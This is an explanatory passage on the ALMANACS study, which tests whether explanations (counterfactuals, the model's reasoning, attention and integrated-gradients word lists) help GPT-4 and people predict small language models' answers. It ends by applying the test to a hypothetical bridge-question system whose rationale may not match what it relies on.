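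Each scenario has five blanks, with 15 possible phrases for each. GPT-4 receives ten versions of a scenario with a model's answers, then predicts the probability that the model will answer yes to another version, which may contain phrases that weren't in the ten. In some runs, the ten examples also include explanations. The new version never does, because an explanation could reveal the answer.

Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation:

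- a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer
- the model's own written reasoning
- the 25 words with the highest attention weights
- the 25 words that mattered most according to integrated gradients

The lists of words are the explanations most like an extractive rationale. The researchers measured error as the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method reliably helped.

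GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. For a simple artificial model, a rough description of how the model worked reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions, and again no kind of explanation reliably improved their predictions. They did benefit from some explanations on hiring decisions, where GPT-4 did not.

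Both models read the whole question before answering, so the result doesn't directly cover select-then-predict systems. The models were also small, with only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a list of 25 separate words is harder to interpret than a sentence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations in prose improved predictions of a model's behaviour, so the failure in *ALMANACS* does not extend to all explanations.

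In a comparable test for the bridge system, people would see several passages with the system's answers and rationales. They would then predict its answer when the last sentence, about the cycle lane, is replaced with "The bridge closed for good in 2003." People who believe the rationale about the lifted ban will predict that the answer stays yes, and they will be wrong if the selector relies on the last sentence.
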